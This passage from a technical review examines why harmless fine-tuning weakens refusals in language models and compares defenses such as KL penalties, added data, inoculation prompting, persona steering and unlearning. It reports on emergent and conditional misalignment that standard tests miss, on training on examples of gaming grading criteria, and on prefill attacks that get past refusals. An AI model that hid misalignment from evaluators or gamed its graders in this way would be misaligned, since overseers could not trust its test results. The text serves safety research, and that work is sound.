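| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A defense that checked only the first step would detect no movement along y. Springer, Lee and colleagues therefore argue that defenses have to track the sensitive directions throughout training.

The proof of the fourth-power law doesn't establish the law for early training, the period it is meant to describe. The safety loss in the example is exactly quadratic, but for a real network the proof allows an error that grows with the cube of the total distance moved, and that distance grows with t. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times as large as t⁴, so the error could be larger than the predicted damage. The mechanism may still be real despite this gap in the proof.

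The main theorems also assume that the original model is optimal on safety, although the researchers show that a weaker condition is enough. The damage they call inevitable depends on the fine-tuning loss bending training toward the sensitive directions. They did not measure this bending, which they consider too computationally demanding.

Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. Using 100 safe answers, they estimated the curvature for each weight matrix and found that a few directions dominated, as the theory assumes. They then fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had a judge model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for the harmless datasets:

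| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Training on the same 100 math problems made the Qwen model much more harmful but barely affected the Llama model. Two of the LoRA runs left Llama's score almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is inevitable.

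The researchers tried to predict the damage with an overlap score that combines each finished update with the estimated curvature. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the safer ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. Batra and colleagues had much more success with a similar expression. Neither result tests the fourth-power law, because a score computed from the finished update can't show how training reached that point.

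Some separate evidence suggests that curvature matters. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned a model with 70 million parameters, then resumed training it on pretraining data. The larger the share of one narrow kind of text in the fine-tuning data, the more curvature contributed to undoing what the model had learned from fine-tuning. This result is about how sharply the fine-tuned behavior degrades, and doesn't show that training bends toward sensitive directions.

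### Does the damage accelerate?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. For comparison, they made a "danger" direction by training on harmful answers and a "safety" direction by training the model to prefer safe ones. Moving the weights along the danger direction made the model less safe, while the safety direction made it safer.

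During the harmless training, the weights kept moving in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. They quickly moved 6.0 units in the danger direction, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Safety therefore depended on how far the weights had already moved, but wasn't proportional to that distance.

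The collapse looks like the acceleration that the curvature theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that movement in the sensitive directions starts slowly and speeds up, and here the movement was fastest at the beginning. This isn't a direct test of the theory, because the danger direction may differ from the directions in which safety has high curvature. The danger direction may also partly reflect the training method, since it and the harmless update both came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from preference training.

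A simpler explanation for the late collapse is the way language models turn scores into probabilities. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that a small change in a model's scores changes the probability p of a safe answer in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.0099 when p is 99% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so the same small change has about 25 times the effect on a model that refuses half the time as on one that refuses 99% of the time. If fine-tuning shifted the scores steadily toward unsafe answers, refusals would decline slowly at first and then quickly, even without any curvature in the fine-tuning loss.

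Their theory divides the push into two parts. The "driving force" comes from the data and depends on whether the training answers look more like the model's safe answers or its unsafe ones. Answers to harmless requests usually begin by helping, so they may push the model toward compliance. The "rebound force" comes from the model itself. Supervised training lowers the scores of tokens the model currently favors unless they appear in the data, so a model whose refusals nearly all begin the same way is easier to change. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is

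−p Σa² + (1 − p) Σb²

where a stands for the probability of each possible next token among safe answers, and b for the same among unsafe ones. Suppose p is 90% and unsafe answers begin with one of ten equally likely words. If refusals begin with one of two equally likely words, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is only −0.08. More varied safety training should therefore last longer, and Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the data.

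This theory assumes that the way training examples influence one another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, whereas the curvature theory relies on the slopes changing as the weights move. Both could be partly right at different stages of training, but this theory suggests varying the safety data as a defense, while the curvature theory suggests tracking the sensitive directions.

### A pull toward earlier behavior

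Pretraining is much longer than safety training, so later fine-tuning might tend to bring back what the model did before it learned to refuse. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, tested this using a "reversion direction" in the model's internal activations, which points back toward behavior established in a large early phase of training. In their main experiments, the cosine similarity between this direction and the change that harmless fine-tuning produced was already 0.43 after the first update and rose to 0.65 by step 20.

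All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That is a fairly low bar, because real activations, unlike random directions, tend to vary along a few main directions. The high similarity after a single update also suggests that harmless training can point toward earlier behavior immediately, without curvature redirecting it. This is again only indirect evidence against the curvature theory, because the theory concerns weights, not activations.

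Blocking movement along the reversion direction cut harmful answers from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. This is better evidence that the direction plays a causal role than the similarity alone, but blocking it also makes the total change smaller. A similarity of 0.65 means that about 42% of the change's squared length lies along the direction, so removing that part shortens the change by about a quarter. If the rate of harmful answers started near zero and grew with the square of the change's length, shortening the whole change by a quarter would by itself lower the rate to about 11%. The reported 8.5%, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points, isn't far below that.

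The intervention may also have done more than block movement, because the model had moved slightly away from its earlier behavior by step 100. The similarity was then −0.21, compared with 0.65 in ordinary training. Poppi and Lukas don't claim their direction is the only one that matters for safety.

Some apparent loss of earlier training may be a general effect of fine-tuning. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied models trained not to let cues in a prompt sway their answers. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, they followed cues more often, but so did the original model, which had never been trained to resist them. In the Gemma models, after subtracting the original model's increase, the researchers could not distinguish any remaining relapse from chance differences between runs. Studies of lost refusals need a similar comparison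 with a model that never received the safety training.

### Total size, one direction or both?

Scaling down a single update shows that size matters when the direction stays the same, and the contrast between Orca and Alpaca suggests that direction matters too. It is less clear that one direction, or even a small set of them, causes most of the damage. *AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, compared the weights of safety-trained and unaligned models. Moving along the line between them preserved safety, while small movements perpendicular to that line could quickly damage it. Because there are so many perpendicular directions, blocking any one of them would offer little protection.

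Another problem is that the main directions in which alignment training changes the weights seem to affect behavior strongly in general, rather than safety specifically. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified these directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on math or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the math skill than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmful behavior.

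When they trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, removing the same directions reduced both harmfulness and math skill. Compared with removing random directions, this made math skill fall faster and harmfulness fall at about the same rate. This conflicts with the small loss of task performance that Poppi and Lukas report. However, one study removed directions from the weights while the other blocked movement in the activations, and only one included harmful data.

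Limiting changes to a model's behavior may preserve safety better than limiting the size of the update. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that strong limits on changes to the first few tokens of an answer preserved safety during later fine-tuning, while the same weak limit on every token did not. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which preserves the internal structure that controls refusal, kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did during training on grade-school math, with competitive math scores.

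Models that refuse less after harmless fine-tuning may still recognize harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 harmless fine-tunes of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using methods from LoRA to full fine-tuning. A simple detector, calibrated on the original safety-trained model, could still identify harmful requests from the activations at the request itself. At the last position before the answer begins, the detector's reading changed along with the loss of refusal (rank correlation between −0.69 and −0.93), so it could flag weakened models without having them generate any answers. The study doesn't establish whether the change at that position causes models to refuse less or only accompanies it.

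## How should update size guide the choice of a safety intervention?

Update size is a good guide for choosing between stronger and weaker versions of one intervention, but a poor one for comparing interventions that work in different ways. In the broadest comparison so far, adding a little harmless data prevented about as much emergent misalignment as a KL penalty did, and it interfered much less with the target behavior. A model can also pass a safety test after a small update and still have a hazard that the test doesn't detect, so a larger update is sometimes better.

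### Limiting the size of the update

Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a test to run on them. In the experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, it worked well for insecure code and much less well for medical advice. Even in the two worst code cases, the safe checkpoints had 75% and 87% of the target skill.

Interpolation moves a finished model part of the way back toward its original weights. It needs no further training, and Kim and colleagues found that going halfway back removed most of the harm from ordinary instruction data at little cost to the task. A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose the original weights minimize the off-target loss, the finished weights minimize the target loss, and both losses are quadratic. Keeping a fraction s of the update then keeps s² of the damage and 1 − (1 − s)² of the progress:

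| Fraction of the update kept | Progress kept | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% |

The last part of the update adds little progress toward the intended behavior and does a lot of damage to unrelated ones. This is a reason to shorten a given update, but not to assume that a short update in some other direction would be safer than a long one.

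Penalties during training can interfere more with learning. Drake and Eberstadt's penalty on distance from the original weights removed the insecure-code skill, and Kim and colleagues' version lowered task scores without making the model much safer.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several other defenses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on subtly bad advice about law, medicine and computer security. They wanted defenses that prevent harmful answers on other subjects but still let the model learn its training data, because a defense that blocks learning in general would also block harmless customization. The table averages their results over the four datasets:

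| Defense | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on change in activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% general data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
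| 5% general data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| 5% general prompts, model's own answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run per dataset. The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but the model learned only about half as much of the target behavior, so part of the improvement may come from learning less. The penalty on activations had almost no effect at any strength tested.

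The KL penalty also kept the model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. But the penalty didn't hinder learning when the symbols kept their usual meanings, or when the model was trained to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The Faroese score rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. One possible reason is that the model's original predictions were much more confident for arithmetic symbols than for Faroese.

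A penalty of this strength shouldn't make the swapped task impossible. Suppose the original model is nearly certain of the old answer and gives the new one a probability of one in a million. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the total loss is −ln p + 0.1 × KL, where p is the fine-tuned model's probability of the new answer. This loss is lowest when p is about 0.91 with forward KL, or 0.69 with reverse KL. The single pass through the data may have been too short, or the penalty may have been stronger than this calculation assumes.

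Where researchers apply the penalty also matters. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data, where it directly opposed the target behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues applied it to other subjects, and their model could still learn to give bad medical advice while behaving well elsewhere. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, this protection was fragile, and misalignment spread again after very little training without the penalty.

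### Adding harmless data

Harmless training data provides examples of the behavior to preserve, so training can correct changes to that behavior as they arise. The data does not limit the size of the update.

Kaczér and colleagues found that examples making up only 5% of the original dataset were enough to prevent most misalignment. Their best method favors answers that misaligned models find much harder to predict than the original model does. It scores each answer by

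(misaligned loss − original loss) / original loss

An answer's score is the difference between its two losses, so an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. The misaligned models were trained on the other harmful datasets, so a company could select examples without knowing what a customer's data contains. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and the researchers filtered these out because training on them made the model less coherent.

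In a 32-billion-parameter model, all three kinds of added data reduced misalignment from about 30% to 5%. Adding the model's own answers left 1.8% of its general answers incoherent, compared with more than 7% for the other two. Adding data mainly requires 5% more training, plus the time to score or generate the examples.

Tests with ordinary questions may overstate this protection. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to write its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22% were misaligned.

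Training on harmless conversations after training on insecure code worked better. With the same formatting instruction, a model trained this way on 10,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original model gave none. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference.

Diluting harmful data can strengthen its effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 970 examples of gaming a task's grading criteria, all with the same opening instruction. When that instruction was present, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary instruction. With this mix, the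 misalignment rate was 15.7% under the first instruction and 4.5% under the ordinary one. These are the highest rates reached during training, so the final rates may be lower.

The researchers suggest that the harmful examples alone don't show whether the bad behavior depends on the task or the instruction. Harmless examples of the same task rule out the task, so the model links the behavior to the instruction. Unrelated data provides less contrast, and with math problems instead, the rate was only 6.0%. A safety check on the harmful examples alone would therefore have missed most of the effect.

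### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting adds to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

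Inoculation adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior. One proposed explanation for its effect is that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. In ordinary training, the push on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Inoculation can therefore shrink the part of the update that teaches one trait while leaving the model free to learn others.

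The instruction's effect depends on its content. Telling the model that it was malicious, or that its code often had subtle errors, greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code. A similar instruction that didn't mention the errors had no such effect. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in small tests that the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the more it suppressed the trait afterward. Some instructions left the model with less of the trait than it had before training.

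Drake and Eberstadt inoculated their 32-billion-parameter model by presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero in 800 answers and was also zero in two further runs. The share of code that was coherent rose from 65% to 87%, but the share of that coherent code with security flaws fell from about 28% to 10%, so the comparison doesn't hold insecure coding constant.

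In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation worked much better in the larger model, where it reduced average misalignment from 30% to 4.5%. In that model, it also reduced misaligned answers on the training subjects from 44% to 32%.

Inoculated models can also have misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. In another experiment, the unwanted behavior returned even when the instructions said the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

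On-policy data, meaning answers the model itself wrote, made misaligned answers less common. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When they used that prompt again in testing, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 22% if another model had.

### Steering during training can backfire

A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it acts out a trait, such as malice, and when it doesn't. Preventive steering adds this vector to the activations only during fine-tuning.

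Steering a model toward malice during training can limit how malicious it becomes, because the weights then have to change the activations less to fit the data. Suppose that fitting some harmful data requires moving the activations 3 units toward the malicious persona. If steering moves them 2 units, the weights have to move them only 1 more, and only that unit remains when steering stops. If steering instead moves them 2 units away from the persona, the weights have to move them 5 units toward it.

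This could explain the reversal described earlier. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment increased by about half in the 32-billion-parameter model and doubled in the 7-billion-parameter one. It rose in all three runs at each size. Steering with random vectors of equal length left misalignment at or below its usual level, so the increase was specific to steering away from the persona.

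Removing a direction from the model's activations, unlike pushing against it, prevents training from lowering the loss by moving the weights along that direction. Training therefore doesn't favor such a move. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues, removes chosen directions during training and restores them afterward. Drake and Eberstadt report that it cut misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in a code-specialized Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

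One experiment removed only the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code. In the main run, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed instead. The shares of insecure code were fairly close, at 8.0% and 10.4%. This is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered, because both runs removed a single direction and the models learned similar amounts.

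Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against the persona helps with insecure code, where the persona is a shortcut, but can backfire with openly harmful advice. Their experiments don't isolate that difference, because the code experiment used LoRA and removed the persona direction, while the medical experiment used full fine-tuning and pushed against the direction. Removing the direction during medical training would be a better test.

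Blocking a few directions can also fail because other directions carry the same behavior. *BLOCK-EM* found that misalignment returned under longer training and traced it to signals already present at or before the constrained layer. This suggests that the chosen features didn't cover every route to misalignment.

Preventive steering had the lowest misalignment rate in the table, but it interfered with learning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it cut misaligned answers on the training subjects from 44% to 13%. In reinforcement learning on grade-school math, training normally raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with strong steering toward malice, accuracy fell to 38%. This is probably because the model had to learn from answers it wrote while steered, and few of those were good. Inoculation prompting and added data didn't prevent learning in the same test.

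Preventative steering can also change behavior that nobody targeted. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used it on three models to limit hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering against hallucination cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 72% to 4%, although the model still hallucinated heavily. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In a 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while safety improved slightly on another.

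General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these runs, so tests of ability alone would have missed the changes in safety. Each setting had only one run, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

### Steering a running model

Developers can also steer a model while it answers users. The weights stay the same, so the update norm is zero, yet the intervention can change every answer.

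Small amounts of steering may have little effect on general knowledge. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) tested four steering vectors, including one for power-seeking, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on 1,710 general-knowledge questions was between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering and 45.9% without it, differences that chance alone could produce.

Stronger steering is riskier. Tang and colleagues reduced hallucination and sycophancy to below 6% in all three models by subtracting the vector for each. Coherence stayed above 89% except in a Llama model steered against hallucination, where it fell to 40%. They also cite three studies in which steering a running model for another purpose changed its refusals or weakened its safeguards.

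Steering applied while the model runs is easy to adjust or switch off, so it is useful for responding quickly to a problem. But the developer has to apply it on every run, and anyone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

### Is the smallest intervention the safest?

Preferring the smallest intervention makes sense if the candidates remove the hazard equally well, act in similar directions and need to be applied only once. Safety interventions often don't meet all three conditions.

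A small update may suppress dangerous behavior without removing the ability behind it. Researchers who study unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, test for this by fine-tuning the model again to see whether the knowledge returns. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), a model whose weights had been changed to unlearn dangerous biology quickly got better at questions about dangerous biology with further training, and eventually did better than the original model did after the same training.

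Larger updates seem to last longer in some cases. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method changes the weights more than the two alternatives it was compared with, and resists relearning better. It also cites earlier work linking greater distance from the original weights to greater resistance. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that where the weights change also matters. An unlearning update should mainly change the weights most important for the unwanted knowledge and avoid those that other abilities need.

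A small update can also do more damage than a larger one if it moves the weights in a sensitive direction, as the earlier examples of uneven curvature showed. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to restore safety after fine-tuning. The method estimates the curvature of the loss on ordinary tasks, then makes harmful answers less likely by moving the weights mostly in directions where that loss is flat.

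In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. The model's math score rose from 72.4% to 76.5%, while its loss on the fine-tuning task increased from 1.2 to 1.3. But the repaired model was still less resistant to attack than the original. When the researchers started its answers with a few words that weren't a refusal, 63% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 47% for the original model.

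Repeated small updates can together do more damage than a single large one. Suppose small updates have a length of 0.1, a large one has a length of 0.5, and damage grows with the square of the distance from the original weights. If the small updates all point the same way, five of them do as much damage as the large one. If their directions are unrelated, it takes 25 to do that much.

The closest evidence on repeated repairs is the length-matched experiment by Rao and colleagues, in which the model went through cycles of misalignment and realignment. A model that keeps receiving new training data may therefore need its safety training again. The experiment didn't compare small repairs with large ones, so it can't show which would last longer.

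### Choosing between a small and a large safety update

Suppose a company's assistant has started answering some harmful requests after a customer fine-tuned it. The company could train a rank-1 adapter on refusals, or fully fine-tune the assistant on refusals mixed with its own answers to ordinary prompts.

The adapter is a reasonable first choice. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did while preserving more of their reasoning, and that rank 1 was enough. For a fair comparison, training for the larger update should include general data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) tests full fine-tuning both with and without such data, because safety training alone can cause forgetting.

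The company should save several checkpoints from each method and choose two that give harmful answers equally often on new, plainly harmful requests. It should use plenty of test requests, since with 800 answers a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. It should then test both models on:

- disguised requests, and prompts that resemble the customer's training data
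- harmless requests that sound harmful
- reasoning and other abilities that users need
- plainly harmful requests again, after both models have had the same further harmless fine-tuning

Here are some invented results:

| Measure | Small update | Large update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, disguised requests | 30% | 12% |
| Harmful answers, plain requests after more fine-tuning | 15% | 4% |
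| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | 3% | 5% |
| Math accuracy | 84% | 82% |

If the company tested only plain requests and ordinary abilities, it would choose the small update. But suppose the assistant receives 1,000 plainly harmful requests each month, 200 disguised ones and 10,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. After another round of customer fine-tuning, the assistant would give 150 + 60 = 210 harmful answers a month with the small update and 40 + 24 = 64 with the large one, assuming the rate for disguised requests doesn't change. The large update would prevent 146 harmful answers a month, but it would also lead to 200 more mistaken refusals and math accuracy two points lower. If the harmful answers could cause serious injury, the large update is probably the better choice.

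The small update would probably be better, however, if the company controls every copy of the model and can repeat the update after each customization. Harmful answers would then fall to 20 + 60 = 80 a month, only 16 more than with the large update. If the company plans to release the weights, it can't rely on users to repeat the small update, so the large update's durability matters much more.

The company should also try scaling back the large update before choosing it. If a version with 70% of the update is equally safe on all these tests and recovers some of the lost math accuracy, it is a better choice than the full update.
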